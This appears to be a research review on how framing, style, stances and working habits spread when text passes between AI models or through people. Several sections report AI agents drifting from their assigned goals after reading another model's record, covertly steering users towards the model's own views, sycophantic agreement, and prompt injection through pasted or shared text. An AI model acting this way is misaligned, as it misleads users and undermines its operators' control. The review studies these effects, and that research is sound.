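# How framings and values spread when outputs pass between AI models

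## What can pass from one model to another, and how it is measured

Language models often read text that other language models wrote. A person copies one chatbot's answer into another, a program forwards one model's output to the next, or several models working on the same task leave each other notes. Researchers want to know whether anything besides the intended information passes along, such as a writing style, a slant, an opinion or a habit of cutting corners. They have studied single exchanges, people who carry text between models, chains of repeated rewriting, simulated groups, the copying of misconduct, training on another model's outputs, and systems in everyday use.

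### A dispute over a housing plan

Suppose a developer wants to replace a car park with a six-storey building of 400 flats, 80 of them at below-market rents. The council has received 212 written objections. A user asks one model to summarise the planning file, then pastes the summary into a second model and asks whether the council should approve the plan. The model that wrote the summary is the sender, the model that reads it is the receiver, and the transfer of text between them is a handoff.

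The summary's content is its facts: six storeys, 400 flats and 212 objections. The receiver is supposed to use these, so nothing has gone wrong if it recommends a smaller building because of the number of objections.

Style is how something is written, for instance with bold headings, short sentences or a closing offer of help. Researchers can count such features. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) tracked features such as boldface, expressions of appreciation and phrases that end a conversation.

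Framing is the choice of what to stress, which words to use and how to pose a question, with the facts held fixed. The summary might open with the objections and mention the flats only in its last line. It might describe the building as "overwhelming" the street, or pose the question as whether the street can absorb 400 flats rather than where 400 households will live. "One flat in five will rent below the market rate" and "four flats in five will rent at the market rate" give the same fact but leave different impressions. Leaving out the cheaper flats altogether goes beyond framing, because the receiver then has fewer facts. Real summaries mix framing and omission, since every summary leaves something out, and an experiment that lets the facts vary cannot show which of the two influenced the receiver.

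A stance is the position a text takes on a disputed question. In this example, it might be that the council should insist on four storeys. A summary can be framed heavily against the plan without taking a stance.

A value is a lasting disposition to prefer some outcomes or actions. Evidence for it must come from how a model behaves on new tasks, not from its wording alone. If a model sides with existing residents against newcomers over the flats, then over a bus depot, then over a school's admission rules, and nothing in its instructions asks for this, it probably has such a disposition. One recommendation about one building is far too little evidence. AI companies use the word in roughly this sense. For example, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, sets out five values for the company's models and cites "situations their instructions don't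 explicitly address" as a reason for them.

### How the receiver uses the summary

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the model runs again. Each step draws from

p(next token | context, weights)

where the context is the text in front of the model and the weights are the numbers inside it that training has set. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the context to developers as a "working memory" and counts the model's own reply as part of it. The pasted summary can therefore affect every word of the receiver's answer. With "overwhelm" in the context, that word and others like it will usually become more likely.

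The context normally holds more than the user typed. Most applications begin it with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the application and which users seldom see. A council might use one to instruct its planning assistant to give impartial advice that fits on a single page. Two applications that run the same model can therefore respond quite differently to the same summary.

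The receiver gets facts, examples and instructions in a single stream of text, so it has to infer how to treat each passage from markers and wording. It could misjudge parts of the housing summary. "212 residents objected" is a fact to rely on, but the summary as a whole can also serve as an example of how to write about planning disputes. A last line such as "Any recommendation should address the building's height" looks like an instruction, although the user never gave it. If the receiver wrongly obeys such text, that is prompt injection, whether or not anyone intended it.

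The label on an assertion can affect how much a model relies on it. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) reports that one open model gave a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one when the assertion supporting it was labeled "Reference" or "Instruction". When the label was "Example", the model gave the right answer the higher probability.

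Developers also try to control this influence by ranking the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of application developers, then those of users. Quoted text, tool outputs and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the October 2026 revision and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. In one example from the 2025 document, a developer tells the model to follow a customer's preferences on style but not on substance. The customer's note asks for a thank-you line and free shipping. A correct reply includes the thank-you line but refuses free shipping, so some influence from quoted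 text is legitimate.

This ranking is an aim, and OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Ordinary pasting also blurs the boundaries the ranking depends on. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) points out that a model usually receives a whole message as one block, even if the chat window recorded which part the user pasted. Unless the receiver works out where the paste begins and ends, it treats the sender's sentences as having the user's authority.

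Developers may also put another model's text where the receiver's earlier replies would normally go. The receiver then continues the conversation with that text presented as its own.

### Context and training

The formula has two inputs, the context and the weights, and a sender's text can reach the receiver through either.

A pasted summary works through context. It changes what the receiving model writes but not the model's weights, so it has no effect on a fresh conversation that doesn't include it. Within one conversation, the effect can last as long as the summary remains in context, but it can be hard to tell how long that is. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software drops part of it and gives priority to the newest and most relevant material. According to OpenAI, the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. The receiver's own replies are also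 context, so if its first answer borrowed the word "overwhelm" from the summary, that word can remain in context after the summary has been dropped. Some applications extend the effect by saving notes and loading them into later conversations. These notes also work through context, so deleting them ends the effect.

Training changes the model itself. Suppose the council collects 5,000 of the sender's summaries and uses them to fine-tune the receiver. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, and Anthropic tells developers that it makes the model start to mimic the patterns in that data. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The receiver may now open every summary of a planning dispute with the objections, even when none of the sender's text is in its context. This habit would carry over into new conversations, so removing it would require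 retraining the model or going back to an earlier copy of the weights.

In theory, the two routes are closer than this suggests. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that running a transformer block (the repeating unit of most language models) with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context but with slightly different weights. The stored weights do not change, however, and the equivalent adjustment disappears when the context is removed, so the practical difference is still large for anyone who has to trace or undo an influence.

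### Four arrangements

In the housing case, a person passes the text between models. People select, trim and correct what they pass on, and they add questions. A user who has just read that the building will overwhelm the street may ask the receiver "how can the council protect the street?", and then the framing is in both the summary and the question. The receiver's input often contains no sign that another model was involved.

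In a fixed pipeline, outputs pass from one model to the next without a person in between. The planning department might have one model summarise the letters, a second write the recommendation and a third draft the public notice, always in that order. If each model receives only the previous model's output, the series of handoffs is a chain. A slant from the first step can then reach the notice without anyone having read the text in between. The fixed order is convenient for research because an experimenter can change one model or one text and keep everything else the same.

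Influence is harder to trace between agents that share a record. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as files, code and messages, and a shared record is a file, log or memory that several agents read and add to. Text in the record stays available long after its author has finished, and many agents may read it, including later runs of the model that wrote it. They may also give it more weight than a pasted summary. OpenAI expects a coding assistant to act in line with a project's instruction files, such as a README, when a user asks it to build a feature. An agent that can edit such a file can in effect instruct later agents.

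In an open network, nobody decides in advance which agents read which outputs. Assistants for the residents, the developer and the council could all post to one public forum, each with a different owner and system prompt. One post can reach many agents at once and return to its sender in altered form. Researchers may have no complete record of who read it, and may find few agents that haven't read similar posts to use as a comparison group.

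### What counts as evidence of spread

Resemblance between two models' outputs is weak evidence that one influenced the other. Models trained on similar data may both open with objections even if neither received the other's output. The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because software usually picks each token partly at random, so a single pair of outputs is little evidence either way.

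The basic remedy is a control without exposure. Say that the receiver gets the council's full file 100 times and recommends approval in 70 runs. With the file and the sender's summary together, it recommends approval in 45. (The figures are invented.) Both groups had the same facts, so the drop of 25 percentage points is the effect of adding the summary. Contagion, in the sense used for behaviour, is a difference of the same form:

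contagion = rate among exposed receivers − rate among unexposed receivers

where the exposed receivers have met a sender that shows the behaviour. A positive result counts only if the two groups are otherwise alike. The design has a price in realism, since the user in the housing case pasted only the summary, and a receiver with the full file may lean on the summary less.

Studies use several kinds of baseline. Panthi and colleagues compare each output with the model's output for the same task without the added text, to avoid counting what the model would have written anyway. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* uses a model's conversations with a copy of itself to identify the model's own habits. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) instead removes one part of the context, runs the model again, and uses the change in its probabilities as the value of that part.

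A control of this sort shows that the summary affected approval, but not which feature of it did. To find out, researchers have the summary reworded, keeping every fact and the order of the points. If approval stays near 45 in 100, the sender's wording had little effect. If approval climbs back towards 70, the wording was responsible for the drop. A further version that also moves the flats to the top would test the effect of the order.

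A model that paraphrases text adds its own stylistic habits, so the choice of paraphraser matters. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), which studies conversations that one model takes over from another, used two paraphrases, one by the receiving model and one by a third model. Both remove much of the sender's style, but only the receiver's own version is in a style the receiver would use. Comparing them helps to separate the effect of the sender's style from the effect of reading any unfamiliar style. A careless paraphrase can also drop a fact or soften a stance.

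Claims about values need a test on a new task. After the housing question, the experimenter asks the receiver about the bus depot and compares its answer with that of a receiver that never saw the summary. This test is worth running twice, once with the summary still in the context and once with it removed. If the weights have not changed and no notes remain, the difference should disappear when the summary is removed. If it does not, either some text was left behind or the comparison was faulty.

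### Three outcomes for the housing case

Imitation means that the receiver's output moves towards the sender's. Like the summary, the recommendation opens with the objections, uses the word "overwhelms" for the building's effect on the street, and has bold headings. The receiver may also copy the stance and recommend four storeys. If an imitating receiver is given two summaries of the same facts, one leaning against the plan and one towards it, its recommendations should lean in opposite directions.

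If the receiver instead returns to its own habits, it will recommend approval about 70 times in 100 whichever summary the user pastes, and lay out its answer as it always does. The text may change a great deal at such a handoff, but the change comes mostly from the receiver. Over many rounds of rewriting, texts that started out different may end up alike, and the state they move towards is called an attractor. A return to the receiver's habits is easy to mistake for imitation when the sender has similar habits, which is a good reason to pair models whose habits differ.

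The receiver's later conduct can change even when its recommendation does not. The receiver may write about the flats in its own style and reach its usual verdict, then give existing residents more weight when it considers the bus depot. If it is an agent, it may skip a check on the depot's figures because the sender's notes recorded skipping one on the flats. The receiver may use none of the sender's phrases, so a comparison of wording would miss the change.

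A single receiver can show more than one of these at once. If it drops the sender's headings but keeps the sender's framing, a study that counts only headings would miss the framing and report a return to habit. While the summary is still in the context, a tilt in later conduct, such as on the bus depot, may be only the old framing applied to a new subject. Before calling the tilt a value, a researcher would want to see it on several unrelated decisions after the summary has been removed from the context.

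## Experiments on a single handoff between two models

### Taking over a conversation

Language models have recognisable writing habits, so a trained classifier can often identify which model wrote a text. *Contagious Fingerprints* used classifiers to measure how far a receiver's writing moves towards the sender's. In eight-turn dialogues, the sender wrote the first four replies and the receiver wrote the rest with the sender's replies in its context. Each receiver also wrote all eight replies itself in a second version of the dialogue. A small model wrote the later user messages in advance, so they were identical in both versions and could not pass on the sender's influence.

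The main test used 140 dialogues and ten pairs of models. The senders were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The receivers ranged from cheaper models made by the same companies to open models, whose weights anyone can download. For the receiver's first reply, a classifier estimated the probability p that the sender had written it. The study reports changes in the log-odds, which are

ln(p / (1 − p))

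On average, the log-odds were 6.52 higher after a handoff than in the receiver's own dialogue, which multiplies the odds by e^6.52, or about 680. A shift of that size would raise a reply's chance of being the sender's, as estimated by the classifier, from 0.1% to about 40%. Classifiers pick up small regularities that readers miss, so a person would not necessarily confuse the two models. Two simpler classifiers, one of which used only 43 features of length, punctuation, formatting and vocabulary, found shifts in the same direction.

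The researchers then varied the sender's four replies to find out what the receiver was responding to. Having another model paraphrase the replies reduced the shift by 2.73 (about two-fifths) with GPT-6 Luna and by 4.33 (about two-thirds) with Qwen2.5-7B. Some of that drop may be due to lost content, because two people who checked a sample judged that 6% to 18% of the paraphrases had lost something important.

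Rewriting the replies in a third model's style gave better evidence. It moved the receiver towards that model by 1.96, or by 1.14 when the analysis excluded short paraphrases that might have lost content. Missing content would not move a receiver towards one particular model, and a preference for its own writing can't explain the move because the receiver had not written the new version. Formatting accounted for part of the effect. Without Markdown, the markup behind bold text and bullet points, the shift fell by 63% for cheaper models from the sender's own company but by only 23% for open models.

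The receivers did not copy sentences from the earlier conversation. When DeepSeek was the receiver, only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in its replies also appeared in that conversation, and masking those sequences left the shift unchanged.

Six turns after the handoff, the shift was still 6.24. The paper also describes the shift as decaying within one or two turns and then staying above zero up to turn 12, which is hard to reconcile with so small a drop. On a new, unrelated task in the same conversation, the shift was 1.48, and most of the open models contributed little to it. In both cases, the sender's replies were still in the context. When the experimenter replaced them with the receiver's own paraphrases after the handoff, most of the lasting effect disappeared for open models. This suggests the receiver kept responding to the old text rather than adopting a new style.

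Some models were much easier to sway than others. When an open model started the conversation, Sonnet moved towards it by 3.98 and Sol by 0.21. Open models moved by 6.8 to 12.9 when they were the receiving model.

These results concern style, not values. The study did not test whether receivers adopted the sender's opinions or priorities, and a receiver could move the full 6.52 without doing so. Receivers kept their own habits when the experimenter asked them after the handoff to flip a coin or choose a random number. Their answers were as easy to tell from the sender's as before.

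### Handing over a task in progress

An agent leaves behind a record of its searches, tool calls and reasoning as well as its replies. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested whether the next model picks up working habits from this record. They gave agents series of linked jobs, such as buying six compatible products on one budget, and changed the model between jobs. For each habit they calculated

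shift = (receiver after handoff − receiver alone) / (sender alone − receiver alone)

A shift of 0 means that the receiver kept its own habit, and 1 means that it matched the sender's.

Working alone, the small model Qwen3.5-4B used 3.8 words per product search, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.2. With the large model's record in its context, the small model moved 94% of the way towards the large model's search length. In the opposite handoff, the large model moved 85% of the way towards the small model's. The researchers also tested deleting the sender's reasoning from the record and, separately, replacing the whole record with summaries. The shifts in words per search were as follows.

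| Sender → receiver | Full record | Reasoning deleted | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.5-27B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-4B → DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash → Qwen3.5-4B | 0.97 | 0.61 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B → Qwen3.5-27B | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Gemma 4 31B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

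Reasoning habits also carried over. After taking over from the small Qwen model, the large one mentioned checking its work about as rarely as the small one did. However, a few habits became less like the sender's, and the researchers ran each condition only once.

The summaries removed most of the imitation, but in web research, both models in a pair searched more after reading summaries than either did with its own full record. This increase is neither imitation nor a return to habit, and researchers who compared the receiver only with the sender could easily misread it.

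These results are about conduct, since the receivers were looking for new products. But they are weak evidence of any lasting disposition, because the new jobs closely resembled the old ones and the record stayed in context.

The inherited record also affected how well the receivers did. Weak models generally improved after a strong sender, and strong models generally got worse after a weak one. The pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which both models had succeeded and failed at the same earlier jobs. Summaries can drop information that the next model needs. The small Qwen model completed only 14.7% of its remaining jobs with summaries of the large model's work, compared with 28.6% with the full record. The large model completed 29.9% with summaries of the small model's work and 23.7% with the full record, so the full record probably contained something harmful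 that the summaries removed.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in programming. Agents fixed bugs in real software, and partway through, a stronger model took over from a cheaper one, or the reverse. The receiver always got the edited files, but the researchers varied how much of the sender's record came with them. The table shows how much of the gap in success rate between the two models each handoff recovered, where 100% would equal the stronger model working alone.

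| Handoff | Full record and files | Files only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 47% | 64% |
| GPT, weaker to stronger | 36% | 84% |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 50% | 28% |
| GPT, stronger to weaker | 79% | 53% |

The stronger receivers did better when they could not see how the weaker model had approached the work. Those that could see it may have repeated its mistakes, but the experiment measured only success and cost, not whether receivers picked up the weaker model's habits. The effect of seeing the record also depends on the task. In web research, where the record contains useful findings, the stronger GPT model recovered 96% of the gap when given the full record.

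*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in every combination of sender and receiver to find out how much depends on each. The receiver wrote only the last reply in each conversation. In one test, requirements on format and wording accumulated over three turns. Switching models changed the rate of meeting all of them by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with the receiver working alone. In the other test, which asked questions about a passage, scores changed by about 4 points at most. Of the 72 combinations of different models, 18 in the first test and 16 in the second had a statistically significant effect, compared with the three or four expected by chance in each.

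The passage stayed in the context throughout, so the receiver could always have gone back to it. According to Khraishi and colleagues, receivers sometimes kept to the sender's earlier answers instead. The researchers described each change in score as a sum:

change = average effect + sender's influence + receiver's susceptibility + remainder

Here each model has one number for how it affects others and one for how others affect it. Added together for each pair, these numbers account for 70% of the variation in the passage test and 74% in the other test, which leaves fairly little that could depend on the particular pairing. *Contagious Fingerprints* fitted the same kind of sum to changes in style, where it explained 62% of the variation with the main classifier but only 32% with a simpler one.

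These percentages don't show how much of the effect comes from the sender and how much from the receiver. Senders' influence was more consistent across the two tests, with a correlation of about 0.6, than receivers' susceptibility, with a correlation of 0.2. Both correlations are rough because they come from only nine models.

### An inherited goal

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested something closer to a value, namely which goal an agent pursues. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to cut emissions instead. The researchers scored drift as

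drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money working against it) / total budget

so that 0 means full adherence to the assigned goal and 1 means full pursuit of the other one.

When the models ran alone for 30 steps, drift from the goal stayed close to zero for all of them except the older GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had other models continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, generally moved further away from it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal of maximising profit, and GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently resisted drift across the versions of the experiment.

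A model's tendency to obey the system prompt did not reliably protect it from inheriting another model's drift. When a user message contradicted the assigned goal, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it still picked up the drift in GPT-4o-mini's record. A history of contrary behaviour seems to affect a model differently from a contrary instruction.

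The evidence is limited because all the receivers in this version continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The receivers also inherited that run's investments. In a variant where the goal changed partway, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but the models could also have adopted the new goal and failed to complete the switch.

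The earlier record can also come from the model itself. In another test, the researchers had each model pursue one goal for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch goals, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched.

### Why a receiver follows what it reads

In several of these experiments, the sender's text stood where the receiver's own earlier replies would normally be. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured what a single answer in that position can do. The study put pairs of yes/no questions to 22 open models, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong supplied the first answer, "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in the other, so that the two differed by exactly one token. The effect on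 the second answer is

coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

Some coupling is reasonable, because calling chess a sport is some reason to call it demanding. But much of the effect had a common cause inside each model. A model processing text computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a pattern in them, called a direction, can represent a piece of information. Armstrong found a direction that represented the first answer regardless of topic. Removing it left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75% in the models trained to follow instructions.

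The direction of the recorded answer's effect on the next answer varied. For some pairs of questions, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely. In one model, changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the effect of the mechanism through which the recorded answer acts. An earlier answer can therefore influence a later one without making the two agree.

Most earlier replies matter little to the final result. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 conversations in which a model had received its task piece by piece. They replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations, chosen because the model had done worse in them than when it got the whole task at once. Most replacements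 changed nothing, but 63.7% of these conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the outcome. Part of that improvement may come from running the model again, although a check on one model found gains beyond this.

A sender's text can also contradict what the receiver learned in training. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave small open models false claims about the colours of familiar things. Qwen2.5-7B went along with the claims 90% of the time when the context stated them firmly, for example that the grass was "definitely purple", and 14% of the time when it described them as unverified rumours. Credible sources, cited evidence and general agreement also made the model more likely to follow the context. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made a difference of only about one percentage point.

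To test whether models use such cues, Shih and colleagues found a direction in the models' activations that separated high-authority from low-authority wording, then swapped the values along it between matching prompts. The models had followed the context more often with high-authority wording, and the swap narrowed this gap by 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. If the direction carried all of the wording's influence, the swap would have reversed the gap, so other processes must contribute. The direction also depended on the subject it was learned from. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed only 9% of the gap, while one learned from those questions closed 57%.

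This suggests that a small change by the sender could matter a good deal in the housing case. If the file records that one resident believes the building will flood the street's drains, and the summary states this as fact, the receiver no longer sees a reason to be cautious. But the experiment used models of at most eight billion parameters and one-word answers, so the effect could be quite different in size for a current assistant writing a full recommendation.

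### Whether a supplied stance is adopted

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether a stance passes from one model to another. A direct test would compare the receiving model's own position after reading summaries that lean opposite ways with its position after reading neither. The closest studies each cover only part of this test.

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stance is preserved when one model call passes text to another. They had a model argue for an assigned position on a debating topic, from strong agreement to strong disagreement on a five-point scale. A separate call to the same model then read the argument and had to name the position. Across 112 topics, none of the nine models recovered the assigned position more than 70% of the time in the standard set-up, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

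Moderate positions were usually recovered least accurately. GPT-5.4 recovered strong agreement in 99.6% of cases but plain agreement in only 14.7%. The second call often read moderate views as strong ones, read neutral arguments as taking a side, and reversed some positions. Part of the loss may come from the task, because a short argument for a view often doesn't reveal how strongly its author holds it. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to check its work and gave it more room to reason, its overall score rose from 59.3% to 77.5%. The second call only had to recognise the sender's stance, so the experiment did not test whether a receiver would adopt it.

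A receiver that rewrites a text may also shift it towards its own view. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models rewrite texts that people had written for or against a proposal. When a rewrite reversed the writer's position, the new position was disproportionately likely to be the one the model already favoured. The senders here were people, but a receiver could change another model's draft in the same way, and it would then be reverting to its own habits.

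Other experiments give a model arguments and then measure its own position. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models sometimes reversed their stance after reading arguments against it, though the effect varied by claim. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tested deliberate persuasion, and GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7% of cases when the persuader relied on relevant information. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the model kept the same verdict through all five turns in 31.5% of 289 conversations. In 44%, its first verdict did not match the view of the persuader's persona, but its last one did.

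These results show that a model's stated position can move a long way within a conversation. But a persuader who pushes for agreement is very different from a summary that merely leans one way. The persuader's arguments may also contain new facts, which could make a change of position sensible.

The nearest everyday equivalent is a system that retrieves documents and passes them to a model along with the user's question. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) argues that the more faithfully a model follows such documents, the more likely their balance of opinion is to carry over into its answer. Someone who controls which documents the system can find could therefore bias its answers without adding any false statements.

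Framing has had more controlled tests, though mostly with short texts. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on slanted questions and premises in law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics, while holding the underlying facts fixed. Models that were accurate on each wording separately did not always answer consistently across wordings. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), reframing a Chinese news headline changed how misleading and how severe models judged it to be, in all four model families tested.

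## People who carry text from one model to another

In the experiments described so far, software passed the text along. When a person carries it instead, the first model's output may change what they think. The person then chooses what to pass on and rewords it, and the second model responds to that wording. Researchers have studied each step, mostly in separate experiments.

### What the sender does to the person

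People often ask chatbots for advice on questions that have no correct answer. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured how far six models tilt such advice towards their own opinions. The 220 questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how much to trust AI. The researchers first made each model pick a side, and treated its usual pick as its own position. In fresh conversations, a user then leaned towards one side and asked for help thinking the question through. Two other models scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had picked. Each question gives two measures:

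own influence = (score when the user agrees with the model + score when the user disagrees) / 2

user's influence = (score when the user agrees with the model − score when the user disagrees) / 2

A model that always argued for its own side at full strength would score 4 and 0, and one that always backed the user would score 0 and 4. The results for the 50 policy questions are below.

| Model | Own influence | User's influence | Replies with no verdict |
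|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Only Grok argued strongly for its own view on policy. On whether governments should cancel student debt, all six of its replies opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned. But every model argued more strongly for its view on moral dilemmas than on policy. They could all set their positions aside when the user just asked for the best argument for one side, where the user's influence averaged 3.87 and the model's own was close to zero.

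Much of the tilt was selective criticism. Across all the subjects, models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user disagreed with them and in 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not mention having a view of its own. One of these replies would look like a neutral assessment if a user pasted it into another chatbot.

Pradhan and colleagues also ran a causal test on the three open models. They found a direction in the activations that separated agreement with the user from disagreement, then pushed the activations along it, against the model's own side. Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, and Ministral's reversed too, but Muse's barely changed. A push of the same size in a random direction had little effect.

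No human users took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether slanted advice changes anyone's mind. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this with writing assistants by asking more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with an assistant that favoured one side were twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. The study's paper, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), reports an effect even among people who spent five minutes on their post, so haste does not explain it.

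*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests, and some read the assistant's arguments as a list beforehand. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group was nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position afterwards than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

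In the other experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's opinions changed. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift.

Ordinary chatbot use may have smaller effects than these, because the researchers set the assistants to take a side, whereas most of the models in the table leaned only slightly on policy. The list of arguments also had less effect than autocomplete, and reading a chatbot's finished reply is more like reading the list. Nobody measured whether the changes lasted.

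### What the person passes on

People often leave a model's text as it is. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs giving their views on political proposals. A model then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own paragraph.

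The model's version nevertheless made the writer seem more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points, to readers who did not know its origin. A model that received this text would get a stronger stance than the person would have expressed alone.

Other studies found very different amounts of editing. In *Product vs. Process* (2025), AI text made up 83.7% of the average composition by students of English as a foreign language. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) collected 36 drafts, of which 58% needed few or no edits and 25% needed major rewriting. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) reports that a professional who used an AI system's draft to fill in a long form kept only 7.9% of the draft's answer text. That figure comes from a single document, but it was a real submission, and people probably edit more carefully when the result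 matters. Someone pasting a reply into another chatbot has less reason to edit it, since nobody else will read it.

The professional's case is the best evidence that people act as a filter. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some further evidence. People judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. When that answer differed from theirs, they switched only 32.7% of the time.

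Rewording can remove a sender's phrases but leave its framing in place. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant. Many had changed its suggestions to sound more like themselves but kept the underlying point. One described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Across 1,291 writing sessions, the odds that a topic such as addiction or online bullying appeared in an essay were 3.97 times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. Counting only the text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association may run the other way, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already written.

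A few interviewees resisted. One found the assistant too positive about social media and wanted to argue against it. In that case the sender still influences the subject of the message, but the receiver gets the opposite stance. If a study averaged over everyone, agreement and resistance could cancel out and look like no influence.

People can also spread the sender's vocabulary without pasting any text, by adopting its words as their own. The word "delve", which ChatGPT favoured, became more common in scientific abstracts soon after ChatGPT's release, but that could be pasted or edited text. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) therefore examined 1.4 million podcast episodes, and reports a measurable influence on speech. Speakers could have learned the words from one another, so it is hard to tell how much came directly from a chatbot.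 GPT-5 favours "delve" much less, so the word is a poor marker of influence from newer models.

### How the receiver treats what it is given

If the sender has changed a person's opinion, the person may simply state the new opinion to the receiver. On a policy question, going by the table above, Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra would mostly back the person, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse would usually avoid a verdict. A model that adds little slant as a sender may therefore reinforce a great deal of it as a receiver.

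How readily a model accepts a factual claim depends heavily on who is said to have made it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took questions that four recent GPT and Claude models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from an unnamed third party, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible source. An answer returned by a lookup tool was especially influential, and most models moved nearly as far when the user only reported that the tool had given this answer. A user who writes "the other chatbot looked this up" may therefore sway the receiving model more than one who gives the same answer as a personal opinion.

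Models that agree too much with users, a behavior usually called sycophancy, seem to treat the user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. Shapira and colleagues found about the same amount of agreement when they told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. This is evidence against a common explanation, that training rewards models for pleasing people.

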